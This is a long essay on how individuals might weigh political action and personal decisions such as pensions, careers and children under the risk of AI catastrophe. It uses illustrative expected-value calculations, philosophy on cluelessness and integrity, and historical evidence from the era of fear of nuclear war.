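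Much of this dispute may not matter for political action. Passing a bill or getting a company to sign an agreement involves a threshold, so Kagan's method applies if the odds are realistic. Nefsky's account is more useful for gradual changes, where one more conversation is like one more drop of water, such as when the public comes to take a danger more seriously.

### A campaign of one million people

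Suppose one million people join a campaign for safer AI. The campaign has a 10% chance of success, and success would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. On average the campaign then cuts the risk by 10% × 0.1%, which is 1 in 10,000. If each member gets an equal share of the credit,

cut in risk per member = (1 / 10,000) / 1,000,000 = 1 in 10 billion.

That sounds like nothing. But there are about 8.2 billion people alive, so one member's share comes to roughly 0.8 expected lives.

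GiveWell, which assesses charities, has estimated that the charities it recommends can save a life for several thousand dollars. At $5,000 per life, joining this campaign does as much good as donating about $4,100. If membership takes 100 hours, someone who could earn more than $41 an hour by working instead would save more lives by donating the money.

Lewis (2023), in *Most*, small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that we routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks, but a one-in-ten-billion chance is ten thousand times smaller. A person could therefore make it a rule to ignore any chance below one in a million. If all million members followed that rule, the campaign would collapse, and 820,000 expected lives would be lost. Yet the campaign's chance of preventing extinction, 1 in 10,000, is well above the limit. Under the rule, a million people would abandon a project that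 one person would carry out if they could do it alone. That is a good reason to apply such a limit to the whole project rather than to each member's part in it.

The assumption that each member contributes an equal share is often false. Kagan mentions a case of Parfit's in which five people together save 25 lives, although four people would have been enough. Dividing the lives equally credits each person with five. But the fifth person added nothing, and if they could have saved someone else during that time, joining the group meant one fewer life was saved. A new member should ask how much joining raises the campaign's chance of success.

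| How the chance of success depends on numbers | Added by one more member | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| It rises steadily from 0% to 10% as the first million people join | 1 in 10 million | 0.8 |
| The campaign is near a tipping point, and the next 100,000 members would raise it from 10% to 15% | 1 in 2 million | 4.1 |
| The campaign is already large, and the next million would raise it only from 10% to 11% | 1 in 100 million | 0.08 |
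| A few ministers will decide and don't care how many members there are | Almost nothing | Almost none |

Only the first row matches the equal share. Members of a campaign also do different amounts of work. If twenty full-time staff account for half of the campaign's chance of success, the average ordinary member's share is about 0.4 lives, even when the chance rises steadily with the number of members. All these figures also depend on the 10% and the 0.1 percentage points, which are invented for the example, and a real campaigner could only guess at them.

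### Not knowing whether it helps

The figures so far leave out the possibility that the campaign does harm. Suppose there is also a 9% chance that it raises the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, perhaps by making a careful developer slow down while a reckless one continues. The net chance of doing good is then 1% rather than 10%, and a member's share falls from 0.8 expected lives to 0.08. At the same price per life, 100 hours of campaigning would do as much good as a $410 donation.

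Few people could defend 10% and 9% as exact figures. Someone might say the campaign has a 5% to 15% chance of helping and a 4% to 14% chance of backfiring.

| Chance of helping | Chance of backfiring | Expected lives per member |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | +0.8 |
| 10% | 9% | +0.08 |
| 15% | 4% | +0.9 |
| 5% | 14% | −0.7 |

If any combination within the two ranges is reasonable, the person can't say whether joining saves lives or causes deaths. Recruiting more members doesn't help, because it multiplies the possible harm as well as the possible benefit. The overlap between the ranges would matter less if the two chances rose and fell together. If the person knew that the campaign was slightly more likely to help than to backfire, whatever the exact chances were, they would know that joining was good on average.

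Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, and discussed it long before anyone applied it to AI campaigns. James Lenman (2000) imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. This seems good, but the woman turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Lenman argued that nearly all the consequences of what we do are hidden from us, so an ethics that judges acts by their consequences can't guide anyone.

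Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, shows that the unforeseen effects of an act don't simply fade with time, and that the good and bad ones only partly cancel out. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A small delay changes which child they have, and so everything that child and its descendants do. The good and bad effects add up like coin tosses. If someone tosses a coin 10,000 times and wins or loses £1 each time, they will typically end up about £80 away from where they started, and that typical distance grows as they go on tossing. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady leads to a better world in the end.

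Greaves argues that this doesn't matter when someone is deciding what to do. There is no more reason to think that helping the old lady will produce a future tyrant than that ignoring her will, so as far as anyone knows the two are equally likely. They cancel out when the expected values of helping and ignoring her are compared, and the benefit of getting her across safely decides the matter. Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule of equal shares, which he considers false. Greaves replies that rejecting the principle altogether would leave no way to criticise someone who was 90% sure, for no reason, that the tyrant would come from helping.

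A campaign to slow down AI is different, because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. A pause might give researchers time to make AI safe, but it might also give the lead to a worse developer. Nobody has grounds for assuming that these effects cancel out. Greaves calls such cases complex and thinks that cluelessness is a real problem in them, especially for people trying to do as much good as possible. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

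Andreas Mogensen (2021) drew a stronger conclusion from imprecise credences. Under one rule for choosing with a range of probabilities, a person must prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. Mogensen argued that someone following this rule might have no grounds to prefer giving to a charity that prevents malaria over one that grants wishes to sick children, because the long-run effects are unknown. The rule would also permit someone with the overlapping ranges either to join the AI campaign or to stay at home.

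The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni has recently argued that people not only don't know how likely the outcomes of their actions are, but are unaware of many of them and think of other outcomes only in very vague terms, such as "AI goes well". Someone in 1900 could not have given a sensible probability to the effects of car ownership on the climate, because hardly anyone had thought that there might be any. DiGiovanni thinks this unawareness leaves the overall value of many altruistic projects undetermined, including work on AI risk.

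*The Cluelessness Objection*, from an online textbook that Chappell co-wrote, recommends concentrating on expected value. The visible effects of saving a life are good, and the invisible ones give us no reason to expect harm. The textbook adds that people may promote expected value best by following rules of thumb, such as "save lives when you can", instead of calculating the odds of every possible outcome. For AI, a similar rule might be "make it easier to notice and correct mistakes".

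This reply is convincing for effects that nobody can foresee, but less convincing where people can already name ways a project might do harm. In those cases, though, they can often choose a different project. Suppose someone thinks a law that makes AI companies report dangerous incidents has a 5% to 10% chance of helping by the same amount, and at most a 2% chance of backfiring. Supporting it is then worthwhile even in the worst combination, a 5% chance of helping and a 2% chance of harm. DiGiovanni could object that the 2% includes only harms someone has thought of. He would be right, but people have to accept that limitation whatever they do, even if they do nothing.

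### Safety efforts that may have sped AI up

The fear of backfiring has a basis in the field's history. In February 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a critic, so his remark is poor evidence of how large the effect was. But nobody disputes that several founders of the leading AI companies read the warnings and decided to build the technology themselves.

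Money intended for safety is also controversial. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith later worked, gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board, hoping to influence how the company handled risks. Critics say the grant helped a company that then started an AI race. Defenders of the grant can say that it was small compared with the billions Microsoft later invested, and that influence over the company was worth having.

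The hardest case is technical research. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of which of two results is better, with the aim of making the systems do what people want. OpenAI later used it to help turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success brought a large amount of money into AI. Christiano has defended the work by arguing that companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful, and that researchers needed a basic method before they could study harder safety problems. His critics think that speeding up AI even slightly did more harm than the research did good.

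Nobody can settle this by looking at what happened, because the question is what would have happened otherwise. If another company would have released a popular chatbot six months later, the research brought the release forward by six months. Whether that was bad depends on what people would have done with the extra time.

These disputes are about large grants, new companies and influential research, so they are less relevant to an ordinary voter or letter writer. Writing to a representative about incident reports is unlikely to lead to a new company. The risk of backfiring seems to grow with a person's influence, so someone considering a job or a large donation should spend much more time thinking about that risk.

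### What an ordinary person can do

Experiments give some idea of whether political action works. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get phone calls from constituents supporting a bill against school bullying. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill, a large effect for so little effort. But few voters or companies were fighting over that bill, whereas calls about AI rules would compete with well-funded lobbyists.

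Demonstrations can matter too. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held on a single day in 2009. Fewer people went where it rained, and rain has nothing to do with politics, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rallies from the effect of existing opinions. Places with good weather later produced more Republican votes, and their members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester led to more than one additional Republican vote. But extreme tactics, such as blocking motorways, reduced public support for a movement in experiments by Matthew Feinberg and colleagues (2020).

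Other research is more discouraging. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared American policy with public opinion on 1,779 questions and found that average citizens had little or no influence once they accounted for what the rich and business groups wanted. Critics reply that ordinary and rich Americans agree on most of these questions, so ordinary people often get what they want. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), a political group asked congressional offices for meetings and told only some of them that the people attending were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to come when their office had been told. This suggests that money buys attention, though the experiment didn't measure its effect on how members of Congress vote.

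The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" shows how hard it is to measure such influence outside an experiment. OpenAI later halted its biggest training run, which supporters could credit to the letter, but the break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's skill at hacking could have been reason enough. Dario Amodei later gave an essay almost the same title, so the idea had evidently spread among the heads of AI companies, though this doesn't show who got it from whom. Estimating the letter's effect would require knowing what the companies would have done that summer without it.

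The ratings in the table are rough judgements based on this evidence.

| Action | Cost | Likely effect | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | An hour or two, plus any study | Up to about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a close national election, and almost none in a safe seat | Low, but the candidate who is better on AI may be worse on other things |
| Writing to a representative | About an hour | Small, and greatest when a specific bill is undecided and few others are writing | Low if the measure itself is sound |
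| Joining a campaign | Several hours a month | Larger than one letter if the campaign is growing or well organised | Moderate, since members share responsibility for its tactics and demands |
| Giving money | Any amount | Depends on what the group could not otherwise do | Low for research on policy, higher for work that could speed up AI |
| Changing career | Years of training and perhaps a lower salary | Very large for a few people, small for many | Highest, because the work may advance AI itself |

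The career row must also be corrected for replaceability, because a safety institute that turns down one applicant will usually hire another. A successful applicant therefore contributes only the difference between their work and the next person's. If they would do the job 10% better, they add about a tenth of its value, plus whatever good comes from the rejected applicant working elsewhere. In *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Venkatesh treats this as a problem that estimates of small chances don't remove. When someone else is ready to do the same thing, the result will be the same without one's own act, so that act has no chance of making a difference, rather than a small one.

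This also applies to people who leave AI companies in protest. Their employers will replace them, perhaps with less careful people. Coxon's resignation probably did more by attracting attention than by depriving Anthropic of a researcher, so someone newspapers wouldn't quote can't expect the same result.

For most people who think the risk might be serious but have no special skills or contacts, actions that take little time or effort are the easiest to justify. An hour spent writing a letter about a well-designed bill doesn't need a high chance of success to be worthwhile. A career change needs much better evidence, and a good reason to think one would do the work better than the people already applying.

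### Reasons that do not depend on results

Many people would say they vote or join a campaign because it is right, not because they have estimated the effect. George Klosko discusses a taxpayer called Greene in a society with a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars. Klosko notes that nobody would miss Greene's few thousand dollars, and that Greene would have more to spend on his family if he didn't pay. Most of us still think he should pay, and the natural explanation is fairness. Greene uses the roads and hospitals that other people pay for, so he has no right to leave the cost to them.

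If AI regulation makes everyone safer, people who do nothing also benefit from other people's campaigning. But someone who doubts the risk doesn't owe the campaigners much help as a matter of fairness. A person who thinks the campaign is a mistake isn't taking advantage of them, any more than a car owner takes advantage of a neighbour who washes the car without asking. Someone who thinks the danger is real, hopes the campaign succeeds and leaves the work to others has a stronger obligation to help.

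Nefsky doubts that such reasons can replace results altogether. Suppose someone says that people should add their pint to the water cart to do their part in a shared project. Nefsky asks why adding the pint counts as doing one's part if it is useless to the project. If it counts because it expresses concern for the thirsty men, a person could keep the water and express the same concern by holding up a banner. She accepts that fairness and participation can matter, but only once there is some reason to think that the contribution could help. By this reasoning, a campaigner who is sure that letters have no effect can't justify writing them as an act of solidarity.

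Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot from a company they consider reckless might worry about being complicit. Katz argues that it is hard to see a purchase as joining in a group action with the company or its other customers. But the purchase still contributes causally to the wrong, even if the company would have done exactly the same without it, and this can make the buyer complicit. Whether the company is doing wrong depends on whether it takes unjustified risks with people's lives. Calling the risk small isn't enough to deny this, because even a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8.2 million expected deaths. A doubter also has to believe that the benefits justify the risk or that the company isn't adding to it. Someone who believes either of these has no reason to cancel their subscription.

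The philosopher Bernard Williams used the following case to explain the value of integrity, or living by one's own convictions. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is opposed to chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with much more enthusiasm. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning leaves out something important, because it treats George's deepest commitments as just one more thing to weigh.

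An engineer who believes AI could kill everyone is in much the same position when a company building it offers them a job. Integrity gives them a reason to refuse even if a less careful person will take the job. An engineer who honestly puts the risk near zero doesn't have that reason, and integrity can also support a sceptic who won't sign a letter that all their colleagues have signed. But it can require that a sceptic's doubt be honest, and not just a convenient belief for someone who wants the salary.

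Parents have duties to their own children that they don't have to strangers, and these duties apply even when harm is unlikely. Parents fit car seats although a serious crash on any given trip is extremely unlikely. So a parent who doubts the risk from AI but can't rule it out can't dismiss it just because it will probably never happen. But while a car seat protects the parent's own child, a member's equal share in the campaign of a million people cuts that child's risk by only 1 in 10 billion, and almost all of the 0.8 lives it is expected to save are in other families. A duty to one's own children can support spending an hour on a letter, but it can't by itself justify giving up every evening with them to campaign.

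## Planning one's own life under the risk

Someone who has voted and written a letter about AI may decide they can do nothing more to influence what happens. They still have to choose how much to pay into a pension, what to study and whether to have children. The consequences of these choices unfold over decades, but some warnings about AI concern the next ten years.

### Saving for a retirement that may never come

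Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely every year, and a 35-year-old plans to retire in 30 years. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance of reaching retirement without a catastrophe is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%.

If the risk is 2% a year, the chance of surviving 30 years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. A yearly risk of 1% comes to almost 10% over a decade, so people who give figures like these take the danger very seriously.

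It makes sense to save less for retirement if a pension has only a 74% chance of being any use. If, as in one of Jones's examples, each doubling of spending adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, they should divide their income between the present and retirement in proportion to how much each counts. Someone who would save 15% if there were no risk gives the present a weight of 85 and retirement a weight of 15. A 74% chance of reaching retirement lowers the second weight to 11.1, so they should save 11.1 / (85 + 11.1), or 11.5%, of their income.

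| Risk of catastrophe | Chance of none in 30 years | Best share of income to save |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15% |
| 5% over the whole period | 95% | 14.4% |
| 1% a year | 74% | 11.5% |
| 2% a year | 55% | 8.8% |
| 5% a year | 21% | 3.6% |

Even at 5% a year, the best amount isn't zero. A person who puts the total risk at 5% should hardly change anything.

For someone who lives to about retirement age, failing to save can also do more harm than saving for a retirement that never comes. Suppose a worker takes home $60,000 a year and can expect a state pension of $20,000 a year. If she saves 15%, she lives on $51,000 a year and has $270,000 after 30 years, even without interest. That adds $13,500 a year to her pension for 20 years. If a catastrophe strikes just before she retires, she will have lived on 15% less than she could have. If she saves nothing and no catastrophe comes, she will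 live on $20,000 a year in old age instead of $33,500, which is 40% less, and it may be too late to go back to work.

Saving for retirement is also easier to reverse than not saving. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and thinks catastrophe very likely, points out in *AI Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) that Americans can empty a retirement account early for a 10% penalty plus tax. Someone who didn't save can't go back and do it. He also advises against borrowing heavily, except for a mortgage. Someone who takes out a loan due in 2033 gains little, because they have to be able to repay it if no catastrophe has happened by then.

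AI could also make savings unnecessary by making everyone rich. Schrager (2026), in *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement*, reports Elon Musk's prediction that people won't need to save for retirement in a decade or two. She is optimistic about AI but advises readers not to count on his prediction. *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a rule that covers both wealth and disaster. Readers estimate the chance that AI will *not* transform the world before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would normally save. Someone who puts the chance at 40% and would normally save 15% of their income would save 6% instead.

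That seems too low, because the rule treats savings as worthless in every transformed world. The post acknowledges that AI might take people's jobs without anyone giving them an income, and they would then badly need their savings. It therefore makes an exception for workers who expect to lose their jobs soon. It makes another for workers whose employers match contributions generously. If an employer matches each dollar, a worker with a 55% chance of reaching retirement gets back $1.10 on average for every dollar paid in, before any interest.

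### What people did when they feared nuclear war

At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%. By 1989 only 29% thought so. The economist Joel Slemrod wondered whether such fears had made people save less.

Slemrod used three kinds of data to test whether people save less when they fear nuclear war. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) added measures of how threatened the public felt to a standard statistical model of American saving after the Second World War. One measure was the setting of the Doomsday Clock, which a magazine founded by atomic scientists uses to show how close it thinks the world is to disaster. Saving tended to be lower when the threat seemed greater.

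He then compared nineteen countries in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990). In countries where the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten percentage points higher, the private saving rate was 4.1 points lower. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving rather than running down their savings, even after accounting for many economic, demographic and psychological differences.

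The 4.1-point difference in the saving rate looks too large for fear alone to explain. If ten more people in every hundred became afraid and stopped saving, a country that had saved 10% of its income would save about 9%. To lower the rate by 4.1 points, those ten people would have to run up large debts. Either many people who didn't call war likely were also saving less, or the fearful countries differed in other ways, such as easier credit or better state pensions. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, the United States combined unusual fear of war with one of the lowest saving rates in the industrialised world. But Americans could also borrow more easily than most people.

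The survey avoids that problem by comparing individuals, but people who worry about war may also be less patient or less hopeful in ways that its questions missed. American households saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983, although far fewer of them expected a war. Other changes, such as rising share prices, may have outweighed the effect of this reduced fear, but in that case the effect can't have been very large.

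People also did not act as if they believed their own numbers. Someone who expects a 50% chance of a fatal war in every decade should expect a one in eight chance of surviving three decades and, by the calculation above, should save about 2% of their income instead of 15%. About half of Americans gave odds like that in 1983, but Americans went on saving. Those who gave these odds may have expected to survive a world war, or they may have said 50% only to express worry, as people often do in surveys about AI.

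According to a popular story, the nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, didn't bother with retirement accounts because they expected to die first. Mowshowitz repeats the story, but one of his readers searched for a source and couldn't find one.

### Study and work

The risk of extinction should have little influence on most decisions about education. Even if the risk were 2% a year, a student would have a 94% chance of finishing a three-year degree before a catastrophe, and someone who needs twelve years to become a surgeon would have a 78% chance. A more likely problem is that AI will be doing the job by the time they qualify.

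Jeff Kaufman writes in *Personal AI Planning* that he is raising his children for "the world of the recent past". He expects most futures with extremely capable AI to be either very good or very bad, and in those his family would be rich or dead whatever he did with his savings. His personal decisions therefore matter most if AI turns out to be no more transformative than the internet.

To put his reasoning in numbers, suppose a specialised course is worth 10 points more than a broad one if AI changes work slowly, 40 points less if AI takes over the specialism, and the same if AI kills everyone or makes everyone rich. The broad course is the better choice unless slow change is more than four times as likely as losing the specialism. The student doesn't need to know the chance of extinction, because neither course is worth more than the other in that case.

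Kaufman's argument is weakest for the futures between his extremes, in which many people lose their jobs without becoming rich. He makes an exception for careers himself, and says that if his children were a little older, he would think hard about how AI might affect each field.

Nobody has been very good at predicting which jobs are safe from AI. When readers discussed Mowshowitz's essay in 2023, one recommended becoming a therapist or a tutor. Another replied that AI would probably be able to do both within a few years, and suggested plumbing. Mowshowitz thought all the earlier predictions had been wrong, but still advised people to learn to code. Coding looks much less safe now that AI systems write so much code. It is probably better to keep several options open than to bet on one supposedly safe occupation. For instance, a medical student who is losing heart because of AI could take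 a year's leave instead of withdrawing, since they may not be able to get back in.

### Having children

People can't undo having a child, and after a certain age they can't reverse a decision not to have one, so advice to keep their options open doesn't help much. A couple aged 28 can wait three years to see how AI develops, but for a couple aged 39, waiting may amount to deciding not to have a child. Even the younger couple gain nothing by waiting unless they can name some news that would change their minds.

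At a constant 1% yearly risk of death from AI, a child who would otherwise live to 80 would live about 55 years on average. At 2%, the average would be about 40 years. A 2% yearly risk would also give a newborn about a one in ten chance of dying from AI before the age of five. Around 1900, nearly one in five American children died before that age. Parents still had children then, but many had little control over how many, so their example doesn't show that people would choose to accept such odds.

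Mowshowitz thinks people should have children even if the world then ends, because he would "much rather exist for a bit than never exist at all". One of his readers decided not to have children because they would probably die young. Another feared that AI might keep people alive in extreme suffering, though others doubted this was likely. People who agree about every probability could still disagree about whether to have children, because the dispute is over whether a short, happy life is a good thing to give someone. For a couple who put the risk at 5% over their child's lifetime, how much they want a child should matter far more than AI.

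A 34-year-old reader of the essay said he had changed nearly everything. He was saving less, putting off fewer pleasures and had become less likely to have biological children. But people who comment on advice for the worried are not typical, and Slemrod's studies measured only saving, so neither shows how often fear of a catastrophe changes family plans. A 2021 survey by Hickman and colleagues of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries may be a better guide. About four in ten said that climate change made them hesitate to have children, though hesitating at that age does not mean they will remain childless.

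Parents also have to decide what to tell their children. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the danger from his, but sees no point in telling them that they may not grow up. Another parent reported that their eight-year-old asked if humans would go extinct during the child's lifetime. The father answered "Definitely not", since humans can't be extinct while the child is alive, but this didn't comfort the child.

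### Living with a danger one can't control

The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, in *The Handbook*, divides everything into what is within our power, such as our opinions, aims and desires, and what is beyond it, such as our bodies, property and reputations. An ordinary person can't control whether AI kills everyone, but trying to prevent it is an aim, and so within their power. The division therefore gives no one an excuse not to try, only a reason not to stake their peace of mind on the result. It helps less with deciding how much to do, because influence comes in degrees and he recognises only two categories.

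The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis (1948), in *On Living in an Atomic Age*, told readers not to exaggerate how new their situation was. Even before anyone invented the atomic bomb, he wrote, they were all certain to die, many of them unpleasantly. If the bomb came, they should be "doing sensible and human things" when it did, such as teaching, bathing the children or playing darts, rather than huddling together and thinking about bombs.

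He saw that this doesn't answer someone who fears for civilisation as well as themselves. He replied that the universe will eventually become lifeless anyway, so the bomb could only bring the end forward. One online reader objects that dying out millions of years early makes a considerable difference. This seems right, since a person who learns they will die at 30 gets little comfort from knowing that nobody lives to 130. *Raising children on the eve of AI*, an essay by a parent, finds the passage about sensible and human things useful but adds that it leaves out trying hard to prevent the disaster.

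People who quote C. S. Lewis's remark about playing darts under the threat of the atomic bomb usually leave out his conclusion. He held that nobody should put survival first, "not even the survival of our species", and that humanity's survival is worth having only if it is achieved by honourable and merciful means. He also thought that a determination to survive "at all costs" is more likely than anything else to destroy a nation or a species. On that view, a government that builds dangerous AI for fear that a rival will do so first is making a mistake, and so is a campaigner who uses violence to stop it.

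Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" essay, published on April Fools' Day 2022, is for people who think humanity is almost certain to die. He told them to stop making their feelings depend on survival and to aim for dignity, which he measured by how much they improve humanity's odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds counts equally, so going from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500 earns as much dignity as going from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2. Someone whose work will almost certainly fail can still see it as worth doing by this measure.

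*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed and should maximise its odds, but calls Yudkowsky's "dying with dignity" framing depressing and demotivating. In card games, an out is a card that could still save a losing player, so the player acts as if it will turn up. Yudkowsky had warned against planning around convenient assumptions, because people rarely stop at one. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a one in a thousand chance of existing. Playing to outs is also easier in cards, because the player knows which cards are left in the pack.

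Mowshowitz shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism but concludes that "Normal Life is Worth Living" however high one's estimate of the danger. He recommends having a little more fun than usual, but thinks living only for fun would feel hollow within a year or so. He also thinks people who stay healthy, solvent and sane will be more useful if a chance to help comes up.

Lewis and Mowshowitz recommend much the same daily life for different reasons. Lewis values playing with the children for its own sake, even if it made him less useful against the bomb, whereas Mowshowitz recommends it partly because it makes people more effective. Lewis differs more deeply from Yudkowsky, who rejects lying or breaking the law to save the world mainly because he expects such schemes to fail. Lewis would reject dishonourable means even if they worked. Someone who puts the risk at 5% has little use for an attitude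 designed for near-certain death, but people can follow Epictetus, Lewis or Mowshowitz without first estimating the risk.

### Does acting make people less afraid?

Research on distress about AI is much less developed than the advice. In 2024, Alkhalifah and colleagues in Saudi Arabia published a survey of 300 people on existential anxiety about AI. In it, 96% reported anxiety about death and about 93% reported anxiety about meaninglessness. These figures are probably so high largely because of the questions. Someone can agree that AI raises frightening thoughts about death and still sleep well, so the survey doesn't show how many people become ill from worrying about AI.

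Research on climate change gives some support to the claim that taking action relieves such fear. Schwartz and colleagues (2022) surveyed 284 American students aged 18 to 35. Students who were more anxious about the climate tended to have more symptoms of depression, but this link was weaker among those who took part in collective action, such as campaigning with a group. Individual action, such as recycling, made no significant difference to this link.

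The students chose whether to campaign, so depression may have kept some of them from doing it. If campaigning did help, the reason may have been the company rather than a sense of control. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people who are anxious about AI to campaign together, write letters alone or meet for an unrelated purpose, and measuring their distress before and afterwards. Until there is good evidence of that kind, nobody should promise a frightened person that activism will make them feel better. A person whose fear stops them sleeping or working should see a doctor, who can treat anxiety without having to judge the risk from AI.
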